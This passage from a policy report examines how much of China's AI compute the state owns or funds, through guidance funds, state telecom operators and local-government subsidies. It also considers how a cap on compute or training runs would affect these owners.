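| National AI industry fund | January 2025 | about 60 billion | Partners' commitments |
| National venture capital guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 billion | Central government's contribution |
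| Xiamen's industry fund | Expanded in 2025 | 5 billion | Planned size |

Registered capital is the amount shareholders have promised to pay in, and the money can take years to arrive. Officials also hope the venture capital fund will attract about 1 trillion yuan from local governments and other investors, but this is a target rather than money the fund already holds.

These sums are large for the chip industry but small for data centres. With its entire 60 billion yuan, the AI fund could buy about 270,000 H100s at the 2025 price, leaving nothing for buildings or power equipment. That would provide roughly 3 percent of the capacity that MIIT wants to add between 2025 and 2030. The fund can do more for Chinese AI by taking stakes in firms that design chips and models than by buying hardware.

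### Targets, money raised and money invested

The announced sizes of guidance funds exaggerate how much the state has at risk. Luong and colleagues counted 1,741 funds in early 2020, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of their combined target of 11 trillion. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (杨 2025) gives a target of 12.19 trillion yuan by 2023, and about 4.5 trillion under management in more than 2,000 funds in mid-2024. Money raised and money under management are different measures, so the lower figure for 2024 is weak evidence that the funds shrank. But the figures suggest that targets have remained far above the money available.

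Some of the money raised never reaches a company. In 2018 the National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture capital guidance funds and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. Managers often could not find suitable companies to invest in, particularly where the sponsor limited them to one region or industry. Luong and colleagues cite a market researcher who found regions setting up AI funds despite having few local AI firms.

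If a compute cap reduced a chipmaker's sales, a fund's shares in that company would lose value, but money still in the fund's account could go into another industry. The government's stake in unspent commitments is mainly political, because redirecting them would mean abandoning an announced plan but not losing the money.

### How well the funds invest

Luong and colleagues read hundreds of Chinese documents, mostly from late 2014 to late 2020, including audits, official policies, press reports and interviews. They found many badly managed funds that duplicated each other's work and avoided young companies. By one count, only about a quarter of investments went to firms in the seed or start-up stage. Yet they judge the funds very likely better than direct state ownership or cash handouts, and found a disciplined minority that raised and invested large sums. The documents are useful for learning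 how funds fail, but they can't establish how common each failure is, because auditors and journalists look for trouble.

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, measured investments instead. They combined two commercial databases with China's company register and traced money from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of ownership. About 73 percent of it passed through intermediate funds, so a list of direct holdings would miss most of it. The funds had total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. From 2000 to 2023 they invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms, an average of about $19 million each.

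Government funds chose weaker firms than private investors did. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had produced, on average, three times as much software as government-backed firms. The government-backed firms then grew faster, increasing their software output by about 500 percent by the end of 2023, though the privately backed firms still produced more in total. The gap in growth rates may partly reflect the government-backed firms' lower starting output, since a firm that goes from two products to twelve grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from six to twenty-four adds more products but grows by 300 percent.

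More than 4,000 AI firms received both government and private investment, and in about 71 percent of the cases where Beraja and colleagues compared dates, the government invested first. Private investors followed most often when a government fund had chosen the firm directly. They may have seen the choice as a sign of official support, or they and the fund may both have recognised a promising company. The study is descriptive and can't separate these explanations.

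Beraja and colleagues also define AI broadly. They searched companies' registered descriptions for keywords including "robotics", "automation" and "big data", and identified 1.4 million AI firms. The $184 billion therefore includes investment in many businesses with little connection to large AI models. It may also omit chip companies whose descriptions use none of the keywords, so public investment in compute could be higher or lower than this figure.

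Private fund managers are less keen on government money than its volume suggests. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) report an experiment they ran with Zero2IPO in late 2019. They surveyed 1,600 firms that manage venture capital and private equity funds, and 688 replied. Each manager rated 20 invented investors from 1 to 10, and a computer randomly chose which profiles mentioned government ties. Managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to introduce them to real investors that matched their preferences.

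Government ties lowered an investor's average rating by 0.11 points, from a mean of about 6.4. The effect is small, but Colonnelli and colleagues estimate that managers would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid an investor with such ties. The estimate is rough because it depends on how much more the managers liked investors that had already put in at least 1 billion yuan. Ties to the central government lowered the rating by 0.33 points. Ties to local governments had no clear effect, perhaps because a city can help with permits and taxes. Private managers, especially the most successful, disliked investors with government ties, while government-owned managers were indifferent. In follow-up surveys, managers complained mainly about political interference in investment decisions.

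A second survey, of 312 investors, had almost the opposite result. These investors strongly preferred fund managers who already had government backing. A state investor may reassure other investors while creating difficulties for the manager.

The experiment isolates the effect of government ties better than records of actual deals could, but it tested the views of fund managers, not start-up founders. It also took place before state money became so dominant. 杨 reports that state-owned and partly state-owned institutions supplied more than 80 percent of commitments in the first half of 2024, and Yue (2025), in *Balancing Safety, Returns and Local Economic Benefits*, gives a similar share for government funds alone. Managers with few private investors to turn to may accept terms they would have refused in 2019.

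Much of this research depends on Zero2IPO. Luong and colleagues use its totals, Beraja and colleagues use its database, and Colonnelli and colleagues ran their survey through it. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* also draws mainly on its statistics. If the company misses failed deals or small funds, all four studies could share the error.

### The 2025 rules and the treatment of losses

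In January 2025 the central government issued its first national guidelines for these funds, the General Office of the State Council's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025). They respond to several of the problems researchers had described: local governments used funds to lure companies away from neighbouring areas, some managers were incompetent or afraid of risk, and officials interfered in individual investments. According to KrASIA's *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?*, governments may no longer create a fund solely to attract business to their area. The guidelines also lengthen the evaluation periods for funds and promise more ways to sell holdings.

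The guidelines now accept some losses, which is the most important change for exposure. China Daily explains that officials should judge a fund on its whole portfolio and its policy results, not on one failed project or one bad year. The government wants the funds to be "patient capital", which, Ma reported in the South China Morning Post, means investing through downturns as well as booms. A manager who follows these rules has less reason to sell a stake in a chipmaker as soon as its profits fall. This makes the state a steadier owner but also keeps public money in the company longer.

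Fund managers who fear blame for a loss can try to make the founder pay for it. They can use a buy-back, or redemption, clause, in which a company or its founder promises to repurchase the fund's shares if the company misses a target, such as listing on a stock exchange by a certain date. Suppose a fund invests 100 million yuan, and the founder promises to repay it with 8 percent simple annual interest if the company hasn't listed within five years. If the company misses that deadline, the founder owes 140 million yuan, even if the shares are worth only 30 million. Paying would cost him a net 110 million, but if he can't pay, the fund still takes a loss and ends up in a lawsuit.

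The evidence on such demands is patchy. A 2019 audit in Dalian found that 11 of 15 projects in one sub-fund had disappointed, and eight of them were in court when the fund withdrew, but the published extract doesn't give the grounds for the lawsuits. In 2016 the head of a food company in Hangzhou told China Times that a competitor had applied to a local guidance fund that wanted its money back within two years, and that the business would have struggled to repay it that quickly. Researchers cited by Luong and colleagues call such arrangements "debt disguised as equity". These cases suggest that funds sometimes try to pass risk back to companies, but they don't show how often funds pursue founders personally.

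Beijing has since tightened its supervision. In December 2025 several ministries issued *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, which requires funds to invest in industries that national plans and catalogues encourage, and warns against crowding out private capital. The State Council's General Office went further in June 2026. As 王 (2026) explains in *从扩规模到提质量* for the Chinese rating agency Dagong, counties may in principle no longer create new funds, governments should merge similar or inefficient ones, and regulators will crack down on disguised debt.

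These rules are in tension because managers should take more risk and forgive honest failures, yet they face closer scrutiny in a field with a history of corruption. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* notes that critics of state investment point to corruption and waste in the semiconductor funds that came before the national AI fund. An official who has seen colleagues investigated may not trust a promise that losses will be forgiven.

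### Exposure to future chip sales

Most evidence on the funds' holdings suggests that they invest more in manufacturers and technology firms than in data centres. Beraja and colleagues found that four industries ranked in the top five for both government and private funds: computers, chips and electronic equipment; software and information technology services; technology promotion; and research. The software category could include some companies that run data centres, and the list covers all the funds' investments, not just those in AI. But the Big Fund, by far the largest of the funds that matter for compute, exists to build the chip industry.

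A chipmaker's value depends on future sales, because it earns money only when someone buys more chips, while a data centre can earn rent from machines it already has. Investors who expected data centres to expand quickly will have paid more for a chipmaker's shares, so a slowdown can lower the value of those shares even if every installed chip stays in use. Official pressure on data centres to use Chinese chips protects part of the market from foreign competitors, but not from a fall in total demand, which a cap might cause.

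International limits would affect AI software firms less directly than chipmakers. Some software firms need ever larger training runs, while others sell products built on existing models and would mainly face a change in the price of compute. A fund that owns both kinds of software firm, along with drone makers and drug companies, would lose less than one that owns only chipmakers.

The 2025 guidelines would help little in a general slump. They allow for some investments to fail while others succeed, but a fall in chip demand would hit the Big Fund's chipmakers and their equipment suppliers together. Because the fund's shareholders include the Ministry of Finance and state banks, most of that loss would fall on the central state, which would also negotiate any cap. A city such as Xiamen has far less at stake in chips and would not take part in the negotiations.

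## State telecom and cloud companies, and the private share of compute

Guidance funds mostly hold shares in companies that make chips and software. The state owns data centres more directly through three telecom operators: China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Private firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also build data centres on a large scale, and they train many of the country's best-known models. MIIT's totals don't separate state from private compute, but the operators' accounts allow a rough estimate of their own compute.

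### From phone networks to AI data centres

The state telecom operators had land, buildings, power connections and optical fibre long before the AI boom. They first hosted other companies' servers, later rented out their own as cloud services, and are now installing AI chips.

The state telecom companies also need a new source of growth. China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) show that communications revenue fell 5.7 percent to 350.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, partly because of a change in value-added tax. Revenue from computing services rose 14 percent to 52.9 billion yuan. Intelligent computing services accounted for only 5.3 billion yuan of that, about 1.2 percent of the company's revenue from its main businesses, though their revenue more than doubled.

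China Mobile can pay for its computing projects without much borrowing. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was 53.9 billion yuan in the half-year. *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* (Ning, 2026) reports that the company planned to invest 37.8 billion yuan in computing networks in all of 2026, up 62.4 percent. That implies about 23 billion in 2025. If the company wrote off all of both years' investment, it would lose about 4 percent of its shareholders' equity.

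### Who appoints the managers and who receives the dividends

A state-owned parent controls each operator's listed company. China Mobile's half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), shows that a subsidiary of the parent holds 68.67 percent of the shares. A few other state-owned enterprises, including the oil company CNPC, hold small stakes.

The Communist Party's Organization Department chooses the top executives of the largest central state-owned enterprises, including the three telecom parent companies, and the listed company's board then formally appoints them. Two of China Mobile's executive directors, including the chief executive, resigned in the first half of 2026 because of a "work transfer". Executives chosen this way may care more about their next posting than about the company's share price.

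Since 2023 SASAC, the state-asset regulator, has appraised central enterprises mainly on total profit and five ratios: debt to assets, return on equity, research spending, labour productivity and operating cash flow. It also grades their work on national technology goals. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) mentions an A grade from SASAC for a cloud-computing research base and a related consortium that the company leads. Managers therefore have a reason to build compute for policy purposes, but idle machines would reduce their companies' profit and return on equity.

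In the first half of 2026, net profit fell by 6.3 percent at China Mobile, about 15 percent at China Telecom and 34.6 percent at China Unicom. China Unicom (2026) attributes its fall partly to the tax change and the timing of staff costs, and expects a much smaller drop for the full year.

The state's share of the operators' dividends goes first to their parent companies. China Mobile declared an interim dividend of 54.4 billion yuan. Its parent owns 68.67 percent and so receives about 37.4 billion, almost as much as the listed company planned to invest in computing networks in the whole year. China Telecom will pay out 75 percent of its half-year profit, or about 14.7 billion yuan (China Telecom, 2026). The parents keep part of their profits and pay part to the Ministry of Finance. The state also collects tax directly from the operators, including about 20 billion yuan in income tax from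 China Mobile for the half-year.

### What the operators have built

The operators' capacity figures don't all measure the same thing. China Mobile's figure includes both its own machines and those it rents from others. China Telecom gives one total for its own machines and a larger one that adds outside machines connected to its scheduling platform. Ning reported 45 EFLOPS for China Unicom in March 2026 without explaining what the figure covers.

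| Operator | AI compute | Total capital spending, first half of 2026 | Latest figure for computing investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 112.7 EFLOPS, own and rented (June 2026) | 61 billion yuan | 37.8 billion planned for 2026 |
| China Telecom | 70.8 EFLOPS owned; 118.8 with connected machines (June 2026) | 32.4 billion yuan | About 20 billion in 2025 |
| China Unicom | 45 EFLOPS, coverage unclear (March 2026) | 24.1 billion yuan | About 8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 |

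China Mobile's total grew by 22 percent in six months, from the 92.5 EFLOPS in its results for 2025. China Telecom's own capacity grew by 54 percent, from 46 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 to 70.8 EFLOPS in June. The year-end figure is from Caixin Global's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026). China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) gives 91 EFLOPS, but this includes connected machines, so comparing it with the June figure would wrongly show a fall.

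The operators are paying for much of this by spending less on phone networks. Their combined capital spending was about 285 billion yuan in 2025, and they plan to spend about 260 billion in 2026. China Unicom's investment in computing rose by more than 80 percent in the first half of the year, to 37 percent of its total investment. Yicai Global's *China Mobile’s First-Half Profit Falls 6.3% as Main Telecom Business Drags* reports that China Mobile's total capital spending rose by 4.5 percent in the same period but was still less than half of its planned budget for the year.

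All three state telecom companies have clusters of about 10,000 chips or more. China Telecom has four, which combine different kinds of chip. China Mobile has several, along with 12 regional AI centres and 1,500 smaller sites near users, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026).

The companies report that most of these machines are busy. China Telecom reports a utilisation rate of 94 percent for its intelligent computing. China Mobile reports more than 90 percent for resources "in service", which may leave out chips installed but not yet offered to customers. Neither company explains whether a chip counts as used whenever a customer rents it or only when it is running computations. China Unicom's rate of 74 percent refers to equipment cabinets, so it measures occupied space rather than chip use.

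### What China Mobile's 7 gigawatts could mean

China Daily reported in September 2026 that the "contracted scale" of China Mobile's AI data centres exceeded 7 gigawatts. The newspaper didn't define "contracted". The term could refer to space that customers have agreed to rent, electricity that suppliers have agreed to provide, or unbuilt projects that local governments have approved.

The 7-gigawatt figure can't be the power that China Mobile's present AI chips draw. An H100 uses about 1 kilowatt, including cooling, so 7 gigawatts would run about 7 million of them and supply about 7,000 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. That is more than three times the official total for the whole country. At the same efficiency, China Mobile's 112.7 EFLOPS would need only about 113 megawatts. Even if its chips used three times as much power for the same work, they would need about 340 megawatts, or about 5 percent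 of the contracted 7 gigawatts.

China Telecom's data centres also have far more power capacity than the company's 70.8 EFLOPS of compute would need. They have nearly 8 gigawatts, while that compute would need about 71 megawatts at the H100's efficiency, or perhaps 200 megawatts with less efficient chips. China Unicom's 1.15 million standard cabinets, at 2.5 kilowatts each, add up to about 2.9 gigawatts. Much of this capacity must be powering ordinary servers and customers' own equipment, or going unused.

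The operators therefore lease out data-centre space as well as own chips. A private company can put its own chips in a state-owned building, and a state operator can rent chips from a private company. Under a cap on chips, the first company's machines would count as private, while a cap on data-centre power would apply to the state-owned building. If "contracted" means signed leases or power agreements, a cap could also leave China Mobile with customers it couldn't serve or electricity it had agreed to buy but couldn't use.

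### The private builders

Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Tencent reported capital spending of about 77 billion yuan for 2024. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, doesn't publish full accounts, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that it planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026.

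These figures total about 364 billion yuan a year, more than four times what the three operators appear to be spending on computing. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different years, include sites abroad and cover more than AI chips. Private spending may have risen since the older figures were reported. But the gap is wide enough that the private companies are very likely spending more on compute than the operators are.

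Bloomberg's sources left it unclear how the state's planned network would work alongside these private data centres.

### Where Chinese developers train their models

The largest private companies can train models on their own clouds, as Alibaba does with Qwen and ByteDance with Doubao. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought its own chips. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek said it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Smaller developers rent more of their compute. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, gets cloud services from Alibaba, one of its investors.

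The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. This compute is outside China, often in data centres owned by foreign companies, so it is not included in China's domestic capacity or the state's share of it.

State telecom operators train their own models, including China Mobile's Jiutian and China Telecom's Xingchen. They also offer models from many developers, with 142 on China Telecom's platform and more than 200 on China Unicom's. Offering these models mainly involves inference rather than training.

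The operators have clusters large enough for serious training. Each of China Telecom's four clusters has about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, although the chips may be slower, and chips of different types are harder to use together. No public register lists where each leading model was trained, and companies often don't disclose the site or who owns the chips. The known cases suggest that developers use private clouds, private clusters and overseas sites more than state clouds, but there are too few cases to estimate the share of each.

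### How much compute the state owns

Based on official capacity totals, the three state telecom operators account for an estimated 10 percent of China's compute. China Mobile's total is 112.7 EFLOPS, China Telecom's is 70.8 and China Unicom's is 45, which together make 228.5 of the 2,185 EFLOPS nationwide in June 2026. Including the machines connected to China Telecom's platform raises the sum to 276.5, or 13 percent. Some of those machines belong to other companies, and more than one operator may have counted the same machines. If half of China Mobile's total were rented, the three would own about 8 percent.

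The precision at which capacity is measured could change the result more. China Mobile uses 16-bit precision. If all three operators did so and MIIT's total was at 8 bits, the operators' totals would have to be doubled to be comparable, and their share would be 21 to 25 percent.

Capital spending provides a second estimate. China Mobile plans to spend 37.8 billion yuan on computing, and China Unicom plans to spend 35 percent of its budget of about 50 billion, or about 17.5 billion. China Telecom spent about 20 billion in 2025 and promised a substantial increase, so 20 to 30 billion is a reasonable assumption for 2026. Together the three would spend about 75 to 85 billion yuan.

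The NDRC forecasts investment of 4 trillion yuan in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, an average of 800 billion a year. The operators' spending would be 9 to 11 percent of that average. Investment will probably start below the average and rise. If the 2026 total were 500 billion, the operators' share would be 15 to 17 percent. Comparing the operators with only Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance gives 17 to 19 percent, but leaves out every other builder.

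| Comparison | Three operators | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported capacity, mid-2026 | 228.5–276.5 EFLOPS | 2,185 EFLOPS | 10–13 percent |
| The same, if MIIT's total is at 8 bits | 457–553 EFLOPS | 2,185 EFLOPS | 21–25 percent |
| Spending in 2026 against the NDRC's yearly average | 75–85 billion yuan | 800 billion yuan | 9–11 percent |
| Spending of the operators and three private companies | 75–85 billion yuan | About 440–450 billion yuan | 17–19 percent |

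A third check uses only new capacity. China Mobile and China Telecom added 45 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026, while the national total rose by 595 EFLOPS. The two companies accounted for 8 percent of the increase, even before any adjustment for the machines China Mobile rents.

Chip purchases would be a better basis for estimating the private share of compute, but the public data, including Epoch AI's count, don't identify enough of the Chinese buyers. An estimate would need the chips' speed and the sales by Chinese chipmakers and foreign suppliers to each buyer. It would also have to separate chips in China from those that Chinese companies use abroad.

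These calculations suggest that the three operators hold roughly 8 to 25 percent of the AI compute in China. The state owns more than this, because city companies, public supercomputing centres, universities and the military also own some, but there is no sound estimate of their total. If the 2 trillion yuan network in Bloomberg's report was part of the NDRC's 4 trillion, which is uncertain, the state could account for half of new investment. The whole state's share might be 10 to 50 percent, but this is a loose guess.

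To narrow the range of estimates for the private share, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) would have to publish capacity by owner, measured at a single numerical precision, and say whether its total includes companies' private clusters. It would also have to divide joint ventures by shareholding, because a data centre that is 60 percent state-owned could otherwise count as wholly public, as 60 percent public, or as private, depending on who counts it.

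### Which limits would bind the operators

A training-run limit would restrict the developers of the largest models, so the operators would mainly lose some rental income. Their own models appear to be small enough to fall below the limits in most published proposals. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of text fragments used in training. China Mobile's Jiutian 35B has 35 billion parameters. If the company trained it on 10 trillion fragments, the training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

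That would break the ban that Scher and colleagues proposed but none of the other three. The calculation assumes that the model uses every parameter to process each fragment. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, which would lower the estimate.

An operator might have to check its customers' work to enforce a limit, even if its own researchers never approached that limit. A customer using a cluster of 10,000 chips as fast as the H100, running at 40 percent of full speed, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

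A capacity cap would apply to the operators because they own chips, so a freeze would stop China Telecom from adding machines whether it wanted them for training, inference or scientific work. If Beijing instead applied the same percentage growth limit to every company, the operators could reach it at very different times. Under a limit of 50 percent a year, China Telecom would have used up its 2026 allowance by June. China Mobile grew 22 percent in the half-year, which at the same rate would come to about 48 percent over a full year, just under the limit.

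Beijing could also divide a national allowance unequally. It could let private developers expand while holding the state operators at their current capacity, or protect the operators and make private companies rent from them. A cap would turn competition for chips and electricity into competition for quotas, which the state would allocate while owning some of the companies competing for them.

### Control without ownership

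The state controls permits and electricity, so it can limit the size of private data centres as well as block them. Large projects have to pass an energy review before construction, and officials can hold a site to roughly 10,000 H100s by approving 10 megawatts instead of 100. They could enforce a capacity cap in much the same way, although more efficient chips would let the owner do more computing with the same power.

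Officials can also influence which chips companies buy. In 2025 they discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet American export rules. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that shipments of the more powerful H200 hadn't begun, even though Washington had agreed to allow sales, and took this as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in domestic chips. In May 2026, nine types of Chinese chip passed a government security review that opened the way to their use in sensitive sectors. They included chips from Alibaba, whose chip purchases the state also guides.

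Licences also give officials control. Companies need permission from MIIT to sell data-centre and cloud services, and the internet regulator reviews generative AI services before they open to the public. MIIT could require companies to comply with a cap as a condition of their licences. The internet regulator's review comes after training, so it can more easily delay a product than prevent a large training run.

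Small "golden" shares give the state rights beyond the size of its stake. In 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator and other state bodies took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. The director can see plans and raise objections but can't outvote the other two. These shares have mostly been associated with control over media and online content, and there is little public evidence that the state has used them to decide how much compute a company may buy.

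These powers are weaker abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, argue that governments can regulate foreign data centres through the companies that run them. A government can claim authority over its own companies wherever they work, and an operator could keep records, check how customers use compute and enforce rules. But a legal claim doesn't guarantee control, and the host country may make a competing claim.

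The study covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of the projects, which made up 5 percent of the total investment value. Richardson and colleagues warn that these figures are probably too low because information on China is scarce, and they could not identify the operator of 53 percent of the projects. If Alibaba trains a model in a Malaysian data centre run by a local company, Beijing can give orders to Alibaba but has no direct authority over the operator.

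## Local-government subsidies and idle data centres

Cities and provinces own data centres through local state companies and subsidise many others that belong to private firms or the telecom operators. In *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, Guo (2026), of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, gives the telecom operators 28 percent of the market, public cloud companies 25 percent and specialist computing firms 22 percent. His only other group is local state companies, so they would hold the remaining 25 percent. He doesn't say whether he is measuring revenue or capacity, so this is only a rough guide to how much compute cities own.

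### Why cities pay for data centres

Officials can benefit from a data centre before it has any customers. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that local governments are judged on the amount invested, the number of racks and total computing capacity. A new site adds to all three as soon as it opens. Losses take longer to appear, and by then the official who approved the site may have moved to a higher post elsewhere.

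Local plans set public targets for these measures. In *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), the Chongqing government aims for 100 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2027, equal to almost 5 percent of the national total in June 2026. It also wants more than 10,000 local companies to use compute. The number of users is a better test than capacity of whether the machines are useful, although a company that rents one chip for a day might count as a user.

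The property slump gave cities another reason to build data centres. Local governments had relied heavily on selling land-use rights to developers, and that income shrank as the housing market fell. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review, links the slump to the data-centre rush. A data centre may bring in little land revenue, particularly if the city offers the site cheaply, but its construction counts towards local investment and growth.

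Cities also hope that data centres will attract AI companies. This is less likely than with factories, because customers can use the chips from another province, which is the aim of East Data, West Computing. Many cities are also pursuing the same industries. According to Huxiu, 119 of the country's 293 prefecture-level cities mention AI in their new five-year plans and 113 mention chips. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, once planned a 1.5 billion yuan computing centre.

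### Land, power, vouchers and debt

A city that provides cheap land gives up revenue, so the subsidy may never appear as spending in its budget. With cheap electricity, the city, the province or a power company has to fund the subsidy every month. Dagong Credit cites an estimate that electricity makes up 60 to 70 percent of data centres' operating costs, but the share is much lower for an AI centre if its costs include replacing chips.

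Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) cites an estimate that running a centre with 1,250 servers costs up to 1 billion yuan a year, mostly for power and depreciation. If each server held eight chips that used as much power as H100s, the centre would have 10,000 chips, and halving the price of electricity in Inner Mongolia would save about 15 million yuan a year, or 1.5 percent of the 1 billion. A discount could help a city win a project from its neighbour, but it couldn't make up for a lack of customers.

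Construction grants cover part of the cost of buildings or equipment. Computing vouchers subsidise the customer. A start-up uses one to pay part of its rental bill, and the city reimburses the data centre. The city spends little on vouchers if nobody wants the machines, but it can spend a grant on machines that nobody uses. According to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), another commentary, the two subsidies together attracted investors who knew little about computing and started projects without real demand.

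Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has published amounts for its scheme. Lian (2026) reports that the city sets aside 128 million yuan a year, including 50 million for computing vouchers, 25 million for projects that use data and 20 million for vouchers to use AI models. These are budget limits, not the share of each customer's bill that the city pays. The 50 million yuan for computing vouchers would rent about 50 eight-chip H100 servers for a year at the average rent in the Yangtze River Delta in September 2026.

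That is small relative to the city's computing capacity. Hohhot has about 120 EFLOPS of AI compute, so the whole 128 million yuan comes to roughly 1,100 yuan a year per H100-equivalent, about 0.5 percent of the chip's 2025 price. The city has also set up a 3 billion yuan industry fund, mainly for computing, AI and data businesses, whose investments could expose it to much larger losses than the vouchers do.

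Some local funds finance infrastructure directly. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi, subsidises compute and rewards electricity use, according to Zhang and Xu (2026). Its 2 billion yuan guidance fund has placed 1.085 billion, giving priority to power and computing infrastructure. Such a fund depends more than the Big Fund does on local data centres finding customers.

A city or a state-owned company can also sign a contract to rent some of the machines, which gives banks a reason to lend to the builder before any private customer has signed up. Sometimes the expectation of state customers was enough to start construction. In July 2025, a project manager at a server company told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail, that investors and local governments built without considering real demand because they expected governments and state firms to buy the compute.

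Local financing companies provide much of the borrowed money for infrastructure in China. The central government limits how much a city can borrow in its own name, but a company the city owns can take bank loans or sell bonds separately. The city may support the company with land, capital or a promise of future business. If a data centre financed this way fails, the company is legally responsible for the debt, but lenders often expect the city to help because a default would make borrowing more expensive for the city's other companies.

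### Conditions on Chinese chips

Public support has increasingly come with pressure to buy Chinese chips. In October 2024, Pan reported in *Tech war* that many government-backed data centres had tacit orders to favour domestic processors and memory. In one case, Jixi, a coal-mining city near the Russian border, agreed with a construction company to build a 14 billion yuan data centre using only Chinese suppliers.

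In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments had increased electricity subsidies, cutting bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres. To qualify, a data centre had to run on domestic chips, according to Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity*. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered the discount, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* lists ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the beneficiaries.

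The companies had complained that Chinese chips increased their power bills. The Financial Times put the efficiency gap with Nvidia's H20 at 30 to 50 percent, which could mean anywhere from 30 percent more electricity for the same work to twice as much, depending on how the newspaper measured it. With electricity at half price, the bill would range from about a third lower than with Nvidia chips at full price to the same. Trivium China (2025) sees the subsidy as an attempt to use China's abundant power to make up for its lack of advanced chips.

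Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) describes the other reported measure. Two people told Reuters that new data centres with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Regulators had ordered sites less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The rule would reach far beyond state-owned companies, since even a small local grant would bring a private project under it.

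Both reports rely on unnamed sources rather than a published order. Reuters said in *China offers tech giants cheap power to boost domestic AI chips* that it could not immediately verify the Financial Times report. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) and the other accounts of the discounts repeat that report, so they add no independent confirmation.

In 2026 Beijing continued to favour domestic chips, but it is unclear how strictly. The draft plan that Bloomberg reported would give local suppliers an 80 percent share, which is looser than a complete ban on foreign AI chips, and MIIT has not set a quota for operators. These developments don't show whether the 2025 order or the power discounts still apply.

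Supply also limits how strictly officials can require state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Huxiu estimates that SMIC's most advanced production lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand for domestic chips exceeds 4.2 million. If those estimates are right, a strict rule would leave some state-funded sites waiting for chips or buying less popular ones that are easier to get.

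### The boom and glut of 2023 to 2025

The building boom began after ChatGPT and GPT-4 convinced investors that demand for AI chips would soar. Developers announced more than 500 data-centre projects from late 2023 to early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. Local governments, state companies and private speculators took part. Some of the announced projects may never have been built, so the count is a better measure of enthusiasm than of capacity.

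As early as April 2024, Shan Zhiguang, a director at the NDRC-affiliated State Information Centre, warned that many places were building to suit suppliers' sales plans rather than demand. Pan also cites a finding by the centre that privately held servers used less than 5 percent of their processor capacity, but this figure was for ordinary processors, not AI chips.

By early 2025 the rental market had slumped. Many companies had stopped training their own large models and were adapting existing ones, such as DeepSeek's. Sixth Tone cites a Chinese newspaper's estimate that only 10 percent of the 144 companies that had registered models in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training. Centres that had planned to rent out large blocks of chips for training lost many of their expected customers.

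The most quoted figure from this period, that up to 80 percent of new computing resources were unused, is among the weakest. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) takes it from MIT Technology Review, which took it from Chinese news outlets. The figure is an upper limit with no clear definition of "unused", and it covers only newly built resources, so it can't be applied to all Chinese compute.

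Reuters published better evidence in July 2025. Four sources put utilisation at around 20 to 30 percent. Reuters also reviewed government procurement documents and found more than 100 cancelled data-centre projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023, or about six times as many per month. But state investment recorded in the same documents rose tenfold, from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, so cancellations may have increased partly because there were more projects to cancel.

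State spending also continued during the glut. Governments had invested 12.4 billion yuan by July 2025, mostly in Xinjiang, even as the NDRC tightened its scrutiny of new projects.

### Why customers stayed away

Some sites were too small for training large models, which takes thousands of chips in one place. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, told Pan that idle government-backed centres tended to be either too small for mainstream demand or far from the biggest cities.

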